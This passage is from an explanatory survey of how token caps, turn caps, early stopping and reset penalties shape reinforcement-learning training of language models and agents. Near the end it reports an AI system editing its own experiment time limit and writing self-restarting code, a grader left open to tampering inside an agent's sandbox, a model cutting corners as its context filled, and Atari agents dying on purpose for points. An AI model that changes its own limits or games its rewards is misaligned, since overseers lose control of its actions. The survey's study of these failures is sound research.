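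In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how the benefit of filtering depends on the cap by training two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with caps between 8K and 20K tokens. Filtering helped substantially at 8K but very little at 20K. Answers that reached the 20K cap were often repetitive text that would never have ended, so filtering protected few sound solutions. At 8K, more of the cut-off answers contained reasoning that was merely long.

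They also found that filtering reduced endless repetition. Loops made up a growing share of an instruction-trained model's cut-off answers without filtering, but that share fell and stayed low with it. The researchers suggest that punishing unfinished answers damages a model's ability to produce the end-of-text token at the right moment. However, the share of loops among cut-off answers can also fall because more answers without loops reach the cap, and at 20K the models trained with filtering did write longer answers.

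The most systematic comparison comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. About 30% of answers reached the cap at the start of the 8K stage. Filtering clearly helped there, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model did better without it:

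| Last stage | Tokens allowed in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Coding, older set | Coding, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32K | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Without filtering | 32K | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| With filtering | 64K | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Without filtering | 64K | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

*Accuracy after the 32K stage, from Liu, Yang and colleagues.*

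The AIME differences are small relative to the noise, since the researchers report a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score even after 64 attempts per problem. The three-point difference on the newer coding problems is more convincing. A model trained without filtering writes more concisely, which helps it finish within 32K tokens. It also kept its lead with 64K tokens, where filtering might have been expected to help because the model has room for longer reasoning.

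These results conflict with those of He and colleagues at 8K, though the studies used different starting models and training questions. Both sets of results show that the filter matters less as the cap rises. The filter protects many sound solutions from being penalized when the cap is short, but when the cap is long, most of the answers it protects aren't worth keeping, and the larger effect is that the model loses pressure to finish.

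*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with a filter meant to make answers shorter. For each question, two small models wrote 16 answers and trained on only the eight shortest. Their answers nevertheless grew longer during training, and by the later stages were longer than in a comparison run with no length control. The paper suggests that this happened because the filter discarded long wrong answers, which would have taught the models not to ramble. The method seemed to work at first only because the software measured the length of just the answers it kept.

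### Using a short cap to teach brevity

A cap can be used to push a model to finish its answers sooner. He and colleagues trained a model in stages, with a cap of 8K tokens in one stage and higher caps in later ones. Before the 8K stage, the model used about 12,500 tokens per AIME answer. Afterwards it used about 5,400 for similar accuracy, with 32K tokens available in both tests. Its answers grew longer again in the later stages, and its accuracy rose too. In another experiment, they compared a run with a 16K cap throughout to one whose cap rose from 8K to 16K at step 540. Both runs ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, but the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

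The short stage may even be necessary. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the 8K stage lowered their model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the following 16K stage raised it to 56.7%. Without the 8K stage, the model levelled off at 51.8%. They think the model had first learned to reason by copying a much larger model's long solutions, which were hard for a small model to reproduce, and that the 8K cap forced it to find a more compact style. Extending the 8K stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 brought no further benefit after the 16K stage.

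A cap that never rises again has a clearer cost. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different caps and then tested it on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training cap | Average length | Average accuracy | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,177 tokens | 56.9% | 83.9% | 28.9% |
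| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 tokens | 55.3% | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 tokens | 52.3% | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 tokens | 49.4% | 77.7% | 19.2% |

*Effect of the training cap, from Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The averages cover all four sets of problems.*

The cap of 8,192 tokens cut the average answer length by 71% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. But accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points, and with a cap of 4,096 it fell by 9.7 points, a third of the model's original score. Before training, over 75% of the model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500. A single cap therefore mainly affects the problems that need long reasoning.

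Their alternative rewards brevity without treating long answers as failures. The cap rises to 16,384 tokens, which few answers reach. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a shorter target length. A further version adjusts the target during training and sets it separately for easy, medium and hard questions, with difficulty measured by how many of the model's answers are correct. The adaptive versions raised the model's AIME accuracy by 6.1 points and cut token use by 63%.

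### Is the cap to blame for the lost accuracy?

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that a plain cap can work just as well, and that the accuracy loss comes from how GRPO handles the rewards. They trained with a target of 4,000 tokens and gave longer answers a reward of zero. With 16 answers per question, they identified several problems:

- A short cap makes the advantages noisier. Their variance before training was 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a cap of 4,000.
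- For nearly half the questions at the start of training, all 16 answers earned zero. With nothing to compare, the model learned nothing from those questions.
- Later, all 16 answers were right for about 40% of questions. These were mostly easy ones with very short answers, and the model settled at around 2,000 tokens even though it could have used 4,000.
- The limit on how far each update can change a token's probability often blocked rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning.

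Part of the noise comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24 and that answer gets an advantage of +3.9. If half are right, each right answer gets +1. A short cap produces more groups with a single success, and which answer finishes in time depends largely on chance. The researchers instead divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of questions, so a single lucky answer has less influence. They also replace questions whose answers all earn the same reward, and they allow larger increases in the probability of rare tokens.

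| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 34.4% | 10,499 tokens | 2,466 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 55.6% | 7,747 tokens | 2,405 tokens |
| Nemotron-8B | 66.4% | 63.5% | 5,996 tokens | 2,735 tokens |

*Results of training with a plain cap and the corrected method, from Liu, Dong and colleagues. Lengths are averages over five benchmarks.*

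The smallest model lost 9.7 points on AIME under the 4,096-token cap used by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, but gained 4.6 points in this study under a cap of almost the same length. Although the studies also used different rewards for wrong answers, such a large reversal is good evidence that a short cap needn't make a model worse at hard problems.

The strongest model in the table lost 2.9 points on AIME even with a more generous target of 6,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the public training questions being too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest changes from training to the original model, but the answers were somewhat longer.

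They also tried more elaborate length penalties with the corrected method. These let them trade accuracy against length but didn't improve both at once. A plain cap has the practical advantage that the model stops writing at the limit, whereas a bonus for brevity, as in the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, requires the model to finish every long answer.

### A cap that almost no answer can meet

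A short cap teaches brevity only if the model can sometimes finish its answer. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trains a model on a critic network's scores instead of an answer checker's verdicts, tests a case where the model mostly can't finish. One run lowered the cap from the usual 5,120 tokens to 1,024, and almost nothing the model wrote was complete. The share of training questions it solved within the cap rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy in validation tests, where it could use 12,288 tokens, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

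From the first step, the critic's average score was about 0.4 higher than the share of answers that were right. Bootstrapping at the token cap would depend on the same kind of judgement about unfinished text, which is a reason to be cautious about using it for language models. If every answer had a 5.5% chance of being right, all the answers in a group of eight would be wrong about 64% of the time, and GRPO, which compares answers within a group, would learn nothing from those groups. Overlong filtering would also discard nearly every answer.

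### Stopping answers that are going wrong

A fixed cap stops good and bad answers at the same length. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, tried to stop only the answers that were likely to fail. Their method, which uses PPO, measures at each step how far the chosen token $a_t$ was from the model's favourite:

$$g_t = \max_a \log \pi(a \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $a$ after the text so far. If the favourite had a probability of 0.6 and the model happened to pick a token with a probability of 0.03, $g_t$ is $\log 20 \approx 3$. The method rescales this number, keeps a running average $z_t$, and stops the answer when

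$$z_t > \beta\,\max\bigl(V(s_t),\,\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the unfinished answer, $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum, and the method adjusts $\beta$ to stop about a quarter of all answers. An answer with good prospects can therefore contain more unlikely tokens before the method stops it.

A stopped answer gets a reward of −1, with no estimated future reward. Li and colleagues cite Pardo and colleagues' work on time limits, but deliberately treat a stop imposed from outside as a termination. This is reasonable if the answer would have failed anyway, which the low value estimate is supposed to ensure. To check, they let the model finish some answers that the method would have stopped. On average, 2.7% of the answers in a batch triggered a stop but would have been right. If the method met its target of stopping a quarter of answers, about one stop in nine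 was a mistake.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.3% with this method and 45.3% with ordinary PPO, while writing 22% fewer tokens during training. The one-point gain is too small to mean much with 32 attempts per problem. The comparison with random stopping is more informative, since accuracy was only 42.4% when the researchers stopped answers at random, equally often and with the same penalty. Without the penalty for stopped answers, the method scored 43.7%, so both the choice of which answers to stop and the penalty seem to matter.

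The method works less well when a model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a high probability to each step of a mistaken argument, $g_t$ stays close to zero and the answer may run to the cap of 8,192 tokens. Li and colleagues have tested the method only on single answers to mathematics problems, where the model never has to wait for a tool or a person to respond.

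## How many turns should a language-model agent get in training?

An agent that searches the web, runs code or uses other tools works in turns. On each turn the model writes an action, such as a search query, and the environment returns a result. The turn cap is the maximum number of these exchanges in an episode. An attempt that reaches the cap usually receives no reward, however close the agent was to finishing.

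As with step caps, if a turn cap is too short for the task, the agent never succeeds and training has nothing to reward, while a long cap wastes compute when the agent is still weak. Suppose a weak agent solves a task in 5% of attempts, always on turn 15, and continues until the cap in the rest. It uses an average of 965 turns per success with a cap of 50, compared with 300 with a cap of 15.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web. Collecting one batch of experience took an average of 14.8 minutes with a cap of 25 turns, and 25.3 minutes after the cap rose to 50 and then 75. At every training step, failed attempts used more tool calls on average than successful ones.

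### Raising the cap in stages

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed limits of 5 and 10 turns on a search task. With 10 turns, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed, while training with 5 turns was stable but levelled off. They suggest that long attempts made the learning signal noisy and let the agent pick up useless habits before it had any useful ones.

The ScalingInter-RL method starts with a low cap on turns and raises it at set points during training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.3% on the search questions, compared with 34.0% when trained without the growing cap. In a text-based crafting game, it scored 91% with the growing cap and 89% without it. Most of the improvement came from training itself, since the original model scored 18.8% on the search questions and 42% in the game.

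Tai and colleagues used a similar schedule, capping attempts at 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, so the later caps mattered only for unusually long attempts.

In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, test scores were at first about the same as with 25 turns, then fell. But this run also kept receiving guidance from a larger teacher model, while the main run stopped receiving it after five steps. Scores also fell in a 25-turn run with prolonged guidance, so the guidance may have caused the decline. The computing time saved early in training is a stronger argument for starting with fewer turns.

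*ContextBudget* (2026) describes a schedule that gradually tightens a different limit, the amount of text that a search agent can keep in view, so that the agent learns to condense its history.

### Setting the cap from successful attempts

These schedules for raising the cap follow the training step, not the agent's progress, and they continue to a maximum that the developer picks in advance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, instead set the cap from the lengths of successful attempts. Their method does the following after each training step:

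1. Record how many turns each successful attempt took, and keep the latest 100 of these lengths.
2. Find the 90th percentile $B$, the length that 90% of these attempts did not exceed. If there are fewer than 20 lengths, leave the cap alone.
3. Add 10 turns of headroom, and keep the result between 5 and 50.
4. Move the cap a tenth of the way towards this target.

For a cap of $K$ turns, the update is

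$$K \leftarrow 0.9\,K + 0.1\,\min\bigl(50,\ \max(5,\ B+10)\bigr)$$

If the cap is 15 and $B$ is 14, the target is 24 and the cap rises to 15.9. If the cap is 50 and $B$ is 18, the target is 28 and the cap falls to 47.8. A cap based on the average length would cut off the harder tasks, and the maximum could come from one lucky attempt that took many unnecessary turns.

The headroom is essential because no successful episode can be longer than the current cap. When the researchers removed it, the cap shrank to 6.8 turns and the agent solved only 15% of tasks. The paper's full listing of the algorithm rounds the cap down after every update. With the settings above, this would cancel the headroom, because the cap could rise only if $B$ had already reached it. An implementation should store the unrounded cap and round only the value it gives to the agent.

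Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where an agent works with nine simulated everyday apps, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool use over several turns. They first trained agents with fixed caps between 10 and 80. Counting the best of eight attempts, success on AppWorld rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed level up to 60. On BFCL, the plateau ran from 20 to 50 turns. They then compared their method with fixed caps and rising schedules:

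| Turn cap | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

*Average success rates over eight attempts for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, from Zhang and colleagues.*

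Elastic Horizon came first in every column, but its lead with the smaller model is only two to three points, about as large as the variation between training runs. The ten-point lead on AppWorld with the larger model comes from a single run of each method. The table also omits an obvious comparison with a fixed cap of 30, which the first experiment suggests would have worked well.

The method did reduce computation. On AppWorld, the smaller model reached a 50% success rate, apparently counting the best of eight attempts, after 36.3 million tokens. That was 28% fewer than the 50.2 million it needed with the cap fixed at 50. The two runs peaked at almost the same rate, 56.9% and 56.5%, but the method used only 6% fewer tokens up to that peak. With the larger model, the method used 25% fewer tokens per step than the fixed cap in the middle of training.

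Developers still have to choose the other settings. Increasing the headroom from 10 turns to 15 lowered success on AppWorld from 39.5% to 25.9%, although the final cap barely changed, from 28.1 turns to 28.7. Moving the cap a fifth of the way towards its target, instead of a tenth, lowered success to 30.9%, again with a similar final cap. The final caps are too similar to explain such large differences, so either the path to the final cap matters a great deal or the results are noisier than the repeated runs suggest.

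### Giving a trained agent fewer turns

Users may allow an agent fewer turns than it had in training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on four tasks and then tested them with different turn limits. The tasks were crossing a grid of ice and holes (at most 70 turns), writing programs with feedback from tests (10), using tools on BFCL (24) and querying databases (10). The researchers always told the model how many turns it had left.

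| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | Usual training | Mixed caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A quarter | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Grid | All | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Programs | A quarter | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Programs | All | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Tools | A quarter | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Tools | All | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Databases | A quarter | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
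| Databases | All | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

*Share of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved in at least one of eight attempts, from Zhu and colleagues.*

The usual training made the model much better when it had all its turns, but worse on all four tasks when it had only a quarter of them. Some grid and tool tasks are impossible in so few turns, but the researchers calculated that the model was still far below the best possible score, both before and after training. In the programming and database tasks, the model submits a complete solution on every turn, so one turn can be enough.

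To find out what training had improved, the researchers compared the next actions of a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training in identical situations. They scored grid moves by their exact value, which they could calculate, and programs by the number of tests passed. The trained model chose the better action in only 43% of grid situations and 47% of programming situations.

The result reversed when the researchers introduced a mistake first. The trained model then chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks. From these positions, it solved 51% of the grids, up from 39% before training, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, up from 23%. Judging by these tests, training mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going, rather than to make better first moves.

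A generous cap could lead to this, as a comparison of two models shows. Suppose model A writes a correct program on the first turn 40% of the time, but has only a 10% chance of fixing a wrong one on each later turn. Model B is right first time in 30% of cases and has a 30% chance of fixing a wrong program on each later turn. A is better with one turn, but with ten turns B solves 97% of tasks and A only 77%. Training therefore favours B if the reward is the same for success on turn 1 and turn 10.

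On the grid, however, the smaller model kept its advantage with few turns when trained with PPO or GiGPO, which give separate credit to individual steps. Neither algorithm solved the problem for programs or databases, where the value of a single step is harder to estimate.

The "mixed caps" in the table come from BudgetMix, the researchers' own remedy. For each training task, it draws one of ten caps, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. An attempt that runs out of turns earns zero reward. BudgetMix improved success by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and about one point with all of them, across three algorithms and two model sizes.

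BudgetMix treats the cap on turns as part of the task and shows the agent how many turns are left, much as Pardo and colleagues' time-aware robots were shown the time left. The usual training also showed the agent how many turns were left, but every attempt started with the full number. Seeing the count didn't prepare the model for short attempts, which it had never practised.

### When running out of turns counts as failure

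Giving zero reward at the turn cap can go wrong, as Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ScienceIDE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faults in scientific simulation programs. Each attempt ended with a finished repair, at the turn cap or at a limit on total tokens. When they scored both kinds of cutoff as failures, the reward rose at first and then fell below its starting level.

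The two limits had worked against each other. A penalty on cut-off attempts falls hardest on those with the most tokens, so the model learned to write less than a third as much per turn. Because it did so little on each turn, more attempts reached the turn cap and were penalized.

The researchers then kept cut-off attempts in the group average but left them out of the loss, which is one of the two forms of overlong filtering. On one simulation program, the share of attempts cut off fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, although turns became slightly longer. The average score on unseen repairs rose from 0.36 to 0.86 on that program and from 0.29 to 0.57 on another. These results come from single training runs with 14 and 21 test tasks, but the improvements are large.

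BudgetMix penalizes an agent for running out of turns, but the method used to train the repair agent does not. Both choices make sense if BudgetMix's cap represents a user's real budget and the repair agent's cap is only there to limit the compute used in training.

The limit also affects comparisons between trained agents. Geng and colleagues gave 15 agents an hour for each of 85 difficult tasks. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%. These figures come from one-hour attempts, so the agents might have worked differently with a ten-minute limit.

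### Stopping an attempt when it stalls

Some attempts stop making progress long before the cap. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in which an agent must ask questions to find a hidden answer. They argue that once the agent's picture of the problem is far enough from the truth, each new reply tends to make that picture less accurate, and the agent starts to repeat itself.

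The wasted turns can also spoil the credit for earlier, useful ones. In PPO, the credit for an action includes later changes in the estimated value. Suppose a good question raises the estimated chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, and the agent then goes in circles for 15 turns, each of which lowers the estimate by 0.03. Without discounting, and leaving aside the final reward, these changes add up to

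$$0.30 - 15\times 0.03 = -0.15$$

Training would therefore discourage the good question. If the attempt stops as soon as the agent stalls and the learner keeps its estimate of 0.5 for that point, the question gets a credit of +0.30.

An agent's beliefs aren't directly visible, so the researchers used simple signs that it had stalled. In a number-guessing game, they stopped an attempt at the first guess that contradicted earlier replies. In a task about identifying hidden electronic circuits, they stopped it after three questions in a row that ruled nothing out. In a task about estimating a user's taste in films, they stopped it when the agent's estimate moved away from the user's actual taste twice in a row. This last rule works only in training, where the user's actual taste is known.

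With these rules, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO improved from 61.7% to 77.8% on circuits. With GRPO, number-guessing improved from 61.3% to 91.4%. Several other gains were below one point, and a model with 3 billion parameters benefited little. The researchers also tested different stopping rules on circuits:

| Stopping rule | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| After 2 useless questions | 69.2% |
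| After 3 useless questions | 77.8% |
| After 4 useless questions | 79.3% |
| At random, 10% chance per turn | 69.0% |
| At random, 20% chance per turn | 57.5% |
| At random, 50% chance per turn | 13.2% |

*Success at identifying circuits after training with PPO, from Zou and colleagues.*

Ending attempts at random on 10% of turns brought almost half the gain of the three-question rule. Part of the benefit therefore comes from shorter attempts, and a lower turn cap might achieve some of it. The rest comes from stopping the right attempts. The best number of bad turns to allow before stopping also varied by task. For film preferences, stopping after two raised success from 42% to 49%, but waiting for seven brought no gain.

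### When agents run out of time because they forget

The number of turns can increase for a reason that no cap will fix. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, allowing more than 300 turns per task. When the history became too long for the model to read, the system was supposed to replace it with a summary.

In one training campaign, the requested summaries were too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. When that happened, the system kept only a short fragment of the history, so agents repeated work they had already done. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more episodes reached their time limits.

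Neither a higher turn cap nor a penalty for long attempts would have restored the missing history, though a developer who saw only the turn count might have concluded that the agents needed one or the other. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what information the agent still has after each summary before changing the reward.

Their system also had a less visible time limit. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, it started about 560 for each batch of 512 and cancelled the rest once 512 had finished. Hard tasks tend to take longest, so they were more likely to drop out of training, even with a high turn cap.

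### Agents that misjudge their budget

An agent that knows its budget can plan around it, but only if it estimates its needs correctly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, the agents had to predict upper and lower bounds on how much more they would spend, and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. They were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts. More capable agents were only somewhat better at these predictions (the correlation was about 0.35). Training improved the agents' ability to stop and warn.

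An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the opposite mistake. In 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that as the model neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, it began to summarise its progress and hurry to finish. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when plenty of room remained (Fortune, 2025). According to fischerafael's commentary *The model that learned to worry*, the model gave precise figures for its remaining space that were consistently too low. To address this, Cognition switched on a version with a million-token window.

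Cognition called this "context anxiety", which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. The remedy suggests that the model was responding to its own estimate of the limit. Training with a token cap could produce such a habit, because an unfinished answer usually gets no reward, but these reports don't test that explanation. Hurrying is sensible when time really is short, as in the robot's "photo finish", but here the model misjudged how much space it had left.

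### An agent that edited its own time limit

A program that can change its own code may also be able to change its limits. In 2024 Sakana AI reported such a case in The AI Scientist, a system that used language models to write and run machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept restarting itself.

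The limit kept the system from finishing its experiment, and the system could edit the code that set it, so changing the limit was one way to complete the task. The edits therefore don't show that the system wanted to keep running. Putting the limit where the agent can't change it prevents this particular edit. T1, a newer system, has a similar weakness because the program that grades each attempt runs inside the sandbox that the agent controls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks for tampering while that program runs.

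## Do free restarts teach an agent to take permanent risks?

In ordinary training, the environment resets after every failure without penalty, so an agent that dies loses at most the reward it could still have earned in that episode. If the same failure would do more damage in the real world, training can favour risks that aren't worth taking.

Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points and carries a 1% risk of death, at a moment when the rest of the episode is worth 10. The expected loss is $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, so training favours the shortcut. If a death in real use does damage worth 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and the shortcut is wrong. In general, a risk is worth taking when

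$$g > p\,D$$

where $g$ is the gain, $p$ the probability of death and $D$ the cost of dying. The shortcut stops being worthwhile when $D$ exceeds 200. Without a separate penalty, training sets $D$ to the remaining value of the episode, which shrinks as a step cap approaches, as in the robot's "photo finish".

Free restarts make the penalty for dying too small, and a designer who knows the real damage can correct it. Here that means subtracting another 990 points for a death, which brings the total penalty to 1,000. For one class of learning problems, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty makes the best policy as safe as the designer wants. The right kind of penalty depends on its purpose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to manage blood glucose in diabetes, uses a penalty that scales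 with the time remaining, so that ending an episode early is always worse than carrying on. This works when the rewards would otherwise make dying attractive, but it understates the harm of a permanent injury late in an episode, which is just as bad as an early one.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An agent can do permanent damage during training, or later, when it acts on habits it learned there. A sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, prevents the damage during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, treats sandboxes as compulsory for agents that use websites, because an agent that is exploring will sometimes press the delete button. Only the finished agent works on the live system, where a person has to confirm risky actions.

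A sandbox does nothing by itself to prevent the second kind of harm. If the agent deletes a customer's files there, any penalty has to come from the reward function.

### A human who blocks fatal actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train Atari agents without a single catastrophe. They declared one outcome catastrophic in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

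1. A person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.
3. The Blocker took over for the rest of training, with the game at full speed.

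Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for the first 16 million frames of play. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in that unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the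 average death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile, but the agents kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone rarely incurs the penalty, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

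A heavy penalty can also make an agent too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross an island without stepping into the water. After early failures, an ordinary agent gave low values to every state and moved back and forth near the start until the 100-step limit. An agent that also observed its distance from the water learned to reach the goal.

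Human supervision becomes expensive when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

$$C = t\,\rho\,N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, $0.8\text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$ comes to about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

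### Why proofs assume that mistakes can be undone

Most proofs that an agent will learn to act well assume that it can recover from any mistake. The usual condition is ergodicity, which *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines as the ability to reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Resets can also make mistakes recoverable, since they return the agent to a start state whatever it has done.

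Without such an assumption, an agent that learns only by trial and error faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen, when it is too late to switch.

Some guarantees avoid this problem by judging the agent only on the states it reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

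According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a condition weaker than full ergodicity is enough, namely that the agent can get from any state to those that the best policy keeps visiting. A fatal state violates even this condition. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a learner's prospects are poor in general environments, and argues that guarantees based on ergodicity therefore have limited relevance to the real world.

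### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies that leave the agent a way home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\bigr] \ge \delta$$

The average covers the states the agent might have reached and every version of the world it considers possible. The same return policy has to work across those possibilities. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it isn't safe to make the trip out.

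Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get permanently stuck in a crater.

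| Required chance of return | Information gained about the terrain |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

*Reduction in the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's map, from Moldovan and Abbeel.*

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution improved exploration here, although too much caution left some ground unexplored. Planning also required more computation, about 5.9 seconds per step at the 98% level instead of 1.6.

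Unlike a penalty, a required chance of return also doesn't account for the size of the damage. If the required chance is 98%, the agent could take the shortcut, with its 1% risk of death, twice before a recall but not three times, whether the damage was valued at 10 or 1,000. The method also needs a model of what the unexplored terrain might be like. *Leave no Trace* instead used a learned value estimate to decide when to abort early.

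### Learning what can't be undone

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order of events. If a vase is always whole before it is broken and never the other way round, the change is probably irreversible. A network looks at two observations from the same episode and learns to predict which came first. For an action $a$ in state $s$, let $\bar\varphi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that the resulting state comes before $s$, and $\varphi(s,a)$ the probability that the agent later returns to $s$ under its current policy. With exact estimates,

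$$\bar\varphi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi(s,a)$$

An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the agent gets back at most 10% of the time.

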